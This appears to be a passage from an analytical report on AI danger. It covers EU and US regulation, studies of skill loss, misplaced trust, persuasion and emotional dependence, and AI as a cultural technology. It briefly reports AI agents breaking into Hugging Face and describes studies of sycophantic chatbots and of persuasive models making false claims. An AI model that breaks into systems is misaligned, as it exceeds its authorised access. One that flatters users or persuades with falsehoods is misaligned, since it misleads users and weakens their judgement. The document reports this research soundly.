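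The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, began by sending model providers formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A request for information is a modest measure, but a company would have no legal duty to answer one under a voluntary commitment.

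### The 2026 delay

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply. They were due to cover Annex III uses from August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

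The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives legislators' reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain in detail how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies, so complying had become more burdensome than legislators had expected. The Commission had also missed its 2 February deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk, and more than 110 EU-based businesses had joined the lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

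The legislators also wrote that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. This is hard to accept for the sixteen months when these rules will not protect people whom a recruitment system unfairly rejects. The legislators presumably mean that the duties will be as strong once they start, but that is only partly true. For example, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance.

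The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date falls under the Act only if its provider later changes the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A company whose recruitment product might not comply therefore has a good reason to release it in November 2027, before the starting date.

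The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

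### Lighter rules in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, asking organisations to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI. A hospital that follows the framework would decide who is responsible for a diagnostic system, work out whom the system could harm, test it on the hospital's own patients, and fix it or stop using it.

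These steps resemble the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but NIST cannot punish anyone who skips them. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law. It can also be revised without waiting for a parliament. However, careless companies can ignore it, and they are probably the main problem.

Individual states have enacted more of the binding rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required risk assessments for the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, calls the bill a significant early effort. In 2025, California enacted a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's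 law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has joined them, so three large states now rely on disclosure and audits.

When a developer has to publish its safety plan, outsiders can compare the plan with what the company does, and an auditor can check the parts that outsiders cannot see. But the company still writes the plan, so a developer in California that promises very little and does what it promised may well be complying with the law. California's legislators have largely left companies to rank the dangers, whereas European legislators did much of the ranking themselves.

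### A pupil's writing assistant

Suppose a school gives its thirteen-year-olds an AI writing assistant that suggests outlines, corrects sentences and comments on drafts. The pupils use it every day, and most of them like it. Three years later, they write good essays with it and poor ones without it. Their teacher wants to know whether the AI Act can help.

The bans, which include one on manipulative techniques and one on reading pupils' emotions, are unlikely to apply to this assistant because it does neither. It might still count as high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that evaluates what pupils have learned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguishes summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which only helps a pupil to improve. Only summative evaluation makes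 a system high-risk under that heading, so whether the assistant is high-risk depends on what else it does.

| Use of the assistant | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| It comments on drafts, and nobody uses the comments for grades | No |
| It writes reports with grades, which the teacher uses for final marks | Yes |
| Pupils choose to use it at home, with no certificate at the end | No |
| It recommends to the school which level of class a pupil should join | Yes |
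| It checks finished homework for plagiarism | No |
| It watches for cheating during an exam | Yes |

The guidelines were published in May and were still a draft in November, as Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) confirms, so the Commission may still change some of these distinctions. It is worried about systems that influence decisions about pupils, because a wrong grade can close off a course or a career. It leaves out systems that give continuous feedback because they "support the learning process". The teacher doubts this. She thinks the daily help that the draft treats as harmless has stopped her pupils learning to write.

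Some duties apply whether or not the assistant is high-risk. The provider must make sure that pupils know they are dealing with AI. It must also put a machine-readable mark on text that the system generates, such as a complete essay, but not where the system only does standard editing, such as correcting a comma. The school must support its staff's understanding of AI, but not its pupils'. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the disclosure rules, points out that a label tells people how content was made, not whether it is true or who takes responsibility for it. A label would help the teacher even less, since her pupils already know that the assistant is a machine.

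The company that made the underlying language model must document it and, if the model is large enough, assess the four systemic risks. A gradual loss of writing ability is not one of them. The company could in theory identify it as a further systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes harm to society as a whole, but nothing in the Code strongly encourages it to do so.

A lawyer for the pupils would have a stronger case with the version that produces grades. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, its provider will have to consider foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft guidelines mention the right to education. The lawyer could argue that a pupil who finishes school without learning to write has received little education. The argument is reasonable but untested, and the Commission's examples of harm concern discrimination, intrusion and lost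 opportunities. The lawyer would also need evidence that the assistant caused the loss. That would probably require a comparison with similar pupils who wrote without it, which the Act does not clearly require anyone to make.

A slow loss of skill probably does not count as a harm when the assistant only gives feedback, and it is unclear whether it counts when the assistant also gives grades. The teacher's best hope is the head teacher, who can stop using the product.

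### What risk regulation assumes

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that describing a harm as a risk is already a choice about values. The law has other ways to deal with danger, such as outright bans and class actions, and legislators who choose risk regulation adopt its assumptions along with its tools.

In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she accepts that there are good reasons for the choice: AI often does harm on a large scale, victims may find it hard to prove what caused their injury, and some of the harm has not happened yet. Courts handle all of these problems badly. A job applicant may not know that software rejected her, but an inspector could examine the software before anyone applied.

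One assumption is that people will use the technology. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for laws that try to fix a technology so that people can use it, without first considering whether they should. If the provider of a grading system finds that the system marks immigrant children down, the provider has to correct it, but no one has to discuss whether a machine should grade children.

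Another assumption is that harms can be measured. Kaminski thinks risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and tends to miss other harms and the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalised. For example, for AI in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a component as a safety component only if it helps to prevent physical harm to people or property. Preventing moral harm or violations of rights is not enough. That is sensible for a water pump, but it shows how officials narrow the definition of harm when they need a clear test.

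Risk regulation also accepts some harm. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", and the provider usually makes the first judgement. If 500,000 pupils take an exam and a grading system gives 2 per cent of them the wrong mark, 10,000 pupils are affected. Whether the benefits justify those errors is a political question, but the provider may document it only as an accuracy of 98 per cent. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones in this way.

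Kaminski adds that the usual regulation of AI does little for people after they are harmed. The fine for a faulty grading system goes to the authorities, not to the pupil with the wrong mark. Lawsuits can compensate the pupil. They also publicize harms that no regulator had thought to list, and Kaminski believes the usual regulation lacks this feedback.

Not all risk regulation is alike, and Kaminski distinguishes four models:

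- American agencies developed a heavily quantitative model between the 1960s and the 1980s, in which officials calculate how much harm to expect.
- American environmental law uses assessments as a form of democratic oversight.
- A British model directs regulators' limited time towards the greatest risks.
- Businesses have their own methods of managing risk, and she puts NIST's standards in this group.

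Environmental assessments and NIST's framework differ in how binding they are and in whom the organisation has to answer to. An environmental assessment gives the neighbours of a proposed road a chance to object. A company that follows NIST's framework may consult the people its software affects, but it is accountable mainly to itself.

Kaminski wrote about a draft of the AI Act, and the final version addresses some of her points. It prohibits certain practices, so it does not assume that people will use every kind of AI. Individuals can also go to court over breaches of the new image bans. Yet even those bans partly follow the pattern she describes. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an image generator does not break them just because it can produce the forbidden pictures. If that is not its purpose, the provider may sell it as long as reasonable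 safeguards reliably prevent such pictures. The law thus bans "nudification" apps but only requires safeguards for general image generators, which is probably right because the generators have many harmless uses.

### Danger in the speech, risk in the paperwork

Companies and institutes that warn about AI also turn danger into risks that can be tested and measured. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that increasingly capable, misaligned systems could cause catastrophic damage. Six days later, the company announced it was bringing in outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, cites both statements to argue that "danger is invoked and risk is administered". She also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which describes an irreversible loss of control and then measures early signs of it with benchmarks,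 and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that calls the industry's safety practices entirely inadequate and then gives the companies letter grades on 37 indicators.

A person can honestly speak of AI as both a danger and a risk. Someone who fears a fire should buy an extinguisher and check its pressure every year. But Parra-Orlandoni is concerned that the two vocabularies support different remedies. People who speak of danger mean things that must never happen, with someone to blame if they do, and this can justify emergency powers. Those who speak of risk think about probabilities and responsibilities, which lead to audits and reports. A good audit will not satisfy someone who thinks the company should not be building the system, and an auditor will regard a warning about the end of civilisation as prophecy.

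She describes several ways this goes wrong. One, which she calls ownerless risk, comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Each large bank measured the risks on its own balance sheet, but the growing danger lay in the connections between banks, which no regulator was responsible for watching. The comparison fits AI fairly well, because the Code of Practice requires each company to give every systemic risk an internal owner, but competition makes all the companies hurry, and no manager at any one of them can own the resulting risk.

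Emergency powers can fail too. During the pandemic, American governors quickly received broad authority but took months to work out details such as which businesses were essential. If a government ordered a halt to advanced AI, officials would need to know immediately which computers to switch off. Thresholds, registers and reporting rules would help them, so people who want a halt have some reason to support routine regulation in the meantime.

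### Too heavy or too permissive

Businesses mostly complain that the AI Act slows innovation. A small company may have to pay lawyers and document its software before it has earned anything, while a large one already has a legal department. Legislators have partly addressed this through the Omnibus, which simplifies several duties for smaller companies and gives them priority in the EU's planned "sandbox", where companies develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision. Legislators also hold that one set of rules for the whole market helps companies, which might otherwise face a different law in each member state.

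The businesses' best argument was about timing, since a company can hardly follow an unpublished standard. That is a reason to finish the standards, but it does not show that the duties are wrong. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so legislators may hear the same argument again in autumn 2027.

Critics on the other side worry that regulation legitimizes models that governments should refuse to allow. Once a company has filed its documents and answered the AI Office's letters, it can tell customers that its model complies with the strictest AI law in the world. This will alarm anyone who believes that nobody should build such models. Regulators can answer that they have already banned some practices, can restrict access to a dangerous model, and would know much less about these models without the documents that companies file. Many critics seem to accept at least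 part of this answer, since civil society groups spent the autumn urging EU leaders to enforce the Act in full, not to replace it.

Regulation is a weaker answer for products that do no obvious damage. The Act lets authorities act against a prohibited practice or a model that breaks the rules, but it gives parents no chance to decide whether they want writing assistants in schools. Kaminski's 2022 draft of *Regulating the Risks of AI* criticises the lack of ways for the public to take part, and suggests tools that legislators have neglected, including liability, design mandates and conditional licensing. Companies can usually sell a product without prior approval, but under licensing an authority would have to agree first and could attach conditions. It might require the maker of a writing assistant to show that pupils still learn to write, but only if officials had already decided that losing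 this ability was a harm.

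## AI danger as harm to human thinking

People who see AI danger as harm to human thinking assume that losing an ability is a harm. AI can harm thinking in four ways. People may lose a skill because AI does the work that used to give them practice, believe a wrong answer because it is well written, have their minds changed by someone using AI, or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These problems often occur together, but not always. A pupil who lets a chatbot do his writing can lose the ability to write even if the chatbot never tells him anything false.

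### Losing a skill

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. Writing a shopping list is one example, and is usually harmless, but offloading becomes a problem when the task was also practice. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews the evidence using an old distinction between performance, or how well someone does during practice, and learning, or what they retain later and under different conditions. Practice that feels harder because learners must remember things and find their own mistakes often produces more lasting learning. AI can remove this struggle, which raises performance but reduces learning, so a teacher who sees only the homework will miss the problem.

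Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high school pupils practising maths. Some pupils had no AI, some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and some used a version with instructions meant to protect learning. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, the trial took place in Turkey, and the protective version gave hints without revealing the answer.

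During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary version and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary version got grades 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. The tutor largely removed this loss. Fan says, a little more cautiously, that the trial detected no loss with the tutor, which does not prove that there was none. But the tutor's large advantage in practice did not produce a clear advantage in the exam.

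Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in three experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In two of them, participants worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and they skipped more of them. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and AI helped weak participants pass that filter. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

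Most of the loss was among people who had asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so less motivated people may have asked for answers more often. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct solution. It seems unlikely that an adult can forget how to subtract fractions so quickly. The participants had probably missed some practice, and some may have been annoyed to lose the help.

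AI can also hinder adults who are learning something for their job. Fan's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and had not finished the task significantly faster. But Fan also describes a supervised trial of 211 people, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61 per cent of the group. Most of the gain remained a week later. It went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

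How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. No trial has proved this, because researchers cannot easily assign people a habit of thinking. Bastani and colleagues came closest by changing the AI product instead.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study in this area and one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and measured electrical activity on their scalps. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched between ChatGPT and no tools, and the former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues call the accumulated harm "cognitive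 debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, that it needed about 159 participants. They also point out that fewer significant connections do not mean that a brain is less active overall, and that the report describes one result from the fourth session in opposite ways on different pages. The search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people with no tools did, which counts somewhat against the idea that any delegation creates a debt. It is also not very surprising that people struggle to quote sentences they did not write. The study justifies a larger one, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT damages brains.

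*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions from several years of ordinary use of ALEKS, an online platform for learning maths. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. After ChatGPT appeared, college students gradually spent less time on the word problems, relative to the graph problems, until the difference reached 27 per cent. The difference reached 31 per cent for high school students, and there was no detectable change for ten-year-olds. In supervised placement tests, where students could not use AI, college students did not speed up.

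The researchers then looked at questions the platform had chosen at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 students in 100 would have answered correctly before, about 53 would now. The fall in the odds could be as small as 2 per cent or as large as 44. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, and the study had not been peer reviewed when FutureEd reported on it. The researchers also did not see anyone use AI, so they cannot say which models were involved. They inferred its use from the timing, the type of problem and the effect of supervision, though it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three.

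### Believing a fluent answer

People often judge an adviser by how she speaks, and check what she says if she hesitates or contradicts herself. This habit does not help much with a language model, which can state a false answer as clearly and confidently as a true one.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers had told the AI to always argue for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the assistant that was always right 67 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong only 21 per cent. When they did not see it, the assistant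 that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38 per cent.

The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, so the participants had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's answers against. A plumber asking about pipes would probably do better. But people tend to ask for advice when they don't know the answer, and the result suggests that they then need feedback from another source. A programmer gets that feedback within seconds if her code fails to run, while someone who asks about a pension may wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was good.

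Chatbots can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule with the help of a GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and more confident that they had found it, and a chatbot instructed to confirm whatever the user already believed had much the same effect. The chatbot misled people by choosing examples that suited their theory, which it could do without saying anything false. People did better with random examples, some of which fitted the true rule but not their own guess.

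In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many had moved from doing a task to checking the AI's version of it. The workers used whichever tools they liked, so the survey does not test a particular model. It also relies on people's reports of their own thinking, which they cannot observe very well. Nor does it show which came first, since trusting the AI may make people careless, or people may trust it on tasks that need little care.

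Better models may reduce this problem, because users who don't check the output will be wrong less often. They may also worsen the loss of skill, since people have less reason to practise something that a machine almost always gets right.

### Persuasion and manipulation

People can also use chatbots to influence others deliberately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

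| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

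AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a human's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could not tell when a persuader was making things up, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt lied to.

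In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation therefore has little long-term effect. But an election campaign might need the effect to last only a week, and nobody knows how daily conversations would affect people. The participants were also paid to keep talking, whereas most voters can stop whenever they like.

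Persuasion gives someone reasons she can weigh, whereas manipulation tries to bypass her judgement. An AI that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes falls between the two, because it offers reasons faster than anyone can check them. She may still end up better informed if the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

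### Emotional dependence

Some people talk to a chatbot as a friend or partner. It is always available and patient and rarely requires anything in return, which can comfort someone who is lonely. The worry is that these users will find other people demanding by comparison and see less of them, and so become more dependent on the chatbot and more willing to accept its opinions.

There is less good evidence about whether chatbots cause loneliness and emotional dependence than about their effects on learning or persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Those who used it more each day also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

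In a 2026 article in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The finding suggests that companies that train their models on what users like may produce dependence without intending to, although wanting to use a product again is much weaker than being unable to do without it.

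### Schools and product design

The ALEKS data show that supervising exams is only part of a solution to the loss of skill. Supervised tests revealed that students knew less, but did not make up for the practice they had missed at home. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 per cent relative to graph problems, so a school that relied on homework would have thought its pupils were improving. To protect learning, teachers probably also need to supervise some of the practice or set work that pupils cannot paste into a chatbot, and both take time.

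Product designers can make people attempt a task before they get help. Lee and colleagues cite research in which users relied less on wrong AI recommendations when the system made them wait for its output. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tool that asks questions about a pupil's argument but will not write or rewrite any of it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked AI for help less often when each request carried a larger penalty. They also improved more than people who faced a small penalty, but less than people with no AI. These differences were small enough that chance could explain them.

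Making a task harder does not always help learners. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some received direct advice on their work and others received only questions to make them reflect. Those given direct advice were much more likely to revise their work, because beginners often did not know what to do with the questions. A mixture of advice and questions worked best. In another trial, 968 people improved considerably at writing with empathy after practising it themselves and having AI assess their attempts.

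### Literacy duties and the ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act deals with human thinking in two main places, and neither covers a gradual loss of skill. One is an AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025 and requires organisations that develop or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. For example, a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers might train its employees to recognise invented figures, but the bank has no similar duty towards its customers.

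Little is known about whether this training works. Jones and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because their participants kept trusting a bad assistant until they saw the correct answers. Staff can learn from a course that AI makes mistakes, but not which of its answers are wrong. Employers might do better to arrange regular checks, such as comparing a sample of the chatbot's answers with the bank's records and showing staff the results.

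The other is the ban on harmful manipulation, which covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

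Under these conditions, a chatbot that argues honestly for a tax cut is legal, however persuasive it is. A chatbot that persuades someone to give 21 pence to charity is probably legal too. The ban might apply to a companion app that pretends to be in distress whenever a user tries to cancel, if the user spends money she cannot afford. A lawyer would still have to prove that the technique changed her decision, which is difficult to show for a single person. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect such changes only because they had thousands of participants and a control group. The ban's effect is also hard to measure, because a company that abandons a manipulative design has no reason to announce it.

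### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone further on emotional dependence. Its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, apply to products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The government had set out its approach in a draft in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would have to:

- tell users clearly that they are talking to AI
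- remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- look for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, and step in when they find them
- have a person take over the conversation if a user talks about suicide
- get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child
- let users leave easily

The draft would also forbid providers from designing products to be addictive or to replace human contact. This makes the company responsible and covers how the product works as well as its output. It is too early to know whether any of these measures reduce dependence. Users can dismiss a reminder in a second. Requiring companies to look for signs of dependence may help more, but they would have to monitor people's emotions to do so, and some users will reasonably regard that as a harm in itself.

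China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that does not bind companies, also lists risks to human thinking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the framework as dividing the risks of using AI into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. In the 2024 version, the cognitive category covered only "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing tastes, and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to influence a population through propaganda. Neither would cover the loss of a skill, such as a student's ability to write an essay.

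### Calculators and short studies

Lee and colleagues mention earlier objections to new tools, by Socrates to writing, by the abbot Trithemius to printing and by teachers of arithmetic to calculators. Civilisation survived all three, which suggests, but does not prove, that it will survive chatbots too.

Critics of calculators were partly right. Many people who grew up with calculators are poor at mental arithmetic, but most of us think the exchange was worth it. Whether another exchange is worth it depends on what people give up. Fan argues that earlier tools took over simpler mental work and schools responded by teaching the harder kind. Someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, but students now hand over much of the harder work as well. In Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, the most common requests were to create something (about 40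 per cent) and to analyse something (about 30 per cent). These figures cover what students asked for, not what they learned, so they do not prove that AI will do more harm than calculators did, but they do show that the history of calculators is a poor guide to the effects of AI.

Some skills also matter most when the machine fails. Lee and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed that automation leaves people to handle the exceptions but takes away the routine work that would have prepared them. A doctor may well have to make a diagnosis when the system is down, whereas few people need to do long division in an emergency.

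A better objection is that most of the studies are short. An effect seen after 15 minutes may disappear as people get used to the tool, or grow as they lose practice. In a trial by Barcaui that Fan describes, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. The ALEKS data cover almost three years since ChatGPT appeared. By contrast, the effects of persuasion had mostly worn off within months. Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim about a whole population in either direction, because the trials are small and most of the large datasets do not measure what people can do without AI.

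This is a good reason not to ban AI from schools, but it does not justify doing nothing. A school that switches to a tutor that gives hints can switch back next year if the evidence changes, which is easier than having a pupil repeat three years of school.

### Responsibility and control

If the problem is how people use AI, companies can easily blame the users. Some remedies encourage this. For example, *PAUSE* (2026) presents a tool that helps people reflect on how much thinking they hand to AI, but it is useful mainly to people who are already worried. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of students in science and technology, neither older students nor those with more experience of AI used it more responsibly. The survey raises the question of how students can be expected to control their use when routine use weakens the abilities they need to do so.

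The cognitive framing is compatible with holding companies responsible, and the best evidence for it supports doing so. Bastani and colleagues used the same GPT-4 in both versions and removed most of the harm by changing its instructions, which any company could do. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that, if audiences cannot recognise false claims, accuracy depends more on the people who build and deploy the AI. Microsoft Research says it is designing tools that "push, provoke, and expand our reasoning". But a company that gives a student with a deadline only a hint may lose her to one that gives her the answer. Schools can partly avoid this problem because they choose the product and can refuse to buy one that hands out answers. For products that people choose themselves, legislators would have to apply the same rules to every company.

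The most serious objection is that a government that protects people's thinking may start to control it. The term "cognitive warfare", as China uses it, could cover both a foreign propaganda campaign and an accurate report that embarrasses the government. The December draft on human-like services also required providers to use training data that reflected socialist core values. Officials who decide which influences are unhealthy have great power over what people hear, and they may believe they are protecting the public.

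One reply is that the law can restrict methods of persuasion without restricting opinions. It can forbid a chatbot from posing as a human or making it hard for users to leave, whatever the chatbot is arguing for. The EU's ban mostly works this way. It also requires proof of significant harm, which makes it weak against slow damage but harder for a government to abuse. Another reply is that people's minds would be subject to outside control even if governments did nothing. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build persuasive AI can already decide which positions it will argue for. This is a good reason to make companies publish those decisions, but not to let a ministry make them.

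## AI danger as a change in culture

People who see AI danger as a change in culture look at society as a whole. A person can use AI every day without losing a skill or believing a falsehood and still take part in a change that she would regret. For example, a novelist might ask a language model for a plot and turn it into a book that her readers enjoy. If ten thousand other novelists ask the same model, bookshops may fill with versions of a few plots, even though the books are good and no author did anything wrong. A study of one user would miss this loss of variety, which appears only when many people are compared.

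### A technology like print or the market

A political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist set out a theory behind this framing in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). They compare language models and image generators with two kinds of older invention.

Cultural technologies, such as writing and print, change how people learn from one another. The statistician Shalizi (2025) explains on his blog that ideas can pass between minds only in an outward form, such as speech, a diagram or an example, and that cultural technologies change how they pass. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, let millions of people coordinate by reducing what they know to simple summaries. If a drought raises the price of flour, a baker will use less of it even without hearing about the drought.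 These summaries are useful because they leave so much out, but this also makes them risky. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models both summarise an enormous body of human writing and let people rework it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings shaped the chatbot's style.

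According to Farrell and colleagues, an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, revises its beliefs and invents new goals, whereas a large model only produces text or images that resemble what people have already made. People treat a chatbot as a character because large systems are easier to think about that way. Farrell and colleagues think the debate over superintelligent agents distracts people from more useful questions, such as who owns the models and who gains or loses from them.

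The claim about agents is the weakest part of the argument. In 2026, *AI as Social Technology* still called it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But companies now give models tools and let them act for hours at a time, and in July some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether those agents had motives matters little to the victims. The rest of the argument still holds, because a system can act on its own and also change a culture.

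Some people who share the cultural framing take the opposite view of whether AI is an agent. In one of more than 200 essays in Elon University's 2026 report *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, the philosopher David Krieger calls AI "primarily a societal and cultural challenge" and says that people must learn to live with it as a "social partner". Krieger (2026) accepts that engineers should make systems safe and that governments should prevent misuse, but he thinks neither is enough. He compares AI to cars, which are not solely to blame for road deaths or urban sprawl because road builders, drivers, regulators and markets all contributed. His essay is an opinion piece, and he offers no evidence beyond such comparisons. But he and Farrell's group both conclude that the remedy lies mostly in institutions, despite their opposite views of what AI is.

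We cannot tell from the history of earlier technologies whether AI will make cultures more alike. Farrell and colleagues recall that the sociologist Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would have a deadening, uniform effect, while John Stuart Mill hoped trade would acquaint people with other ways of life. Farrell and colleagues see a reason to side with Weber, because AI models are less accurate about situations that are rare in their training data than about common ones. They also see a reason for hope, because developers could build many models with different perspectives and have them argue with one another.

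### Better texts, less variety

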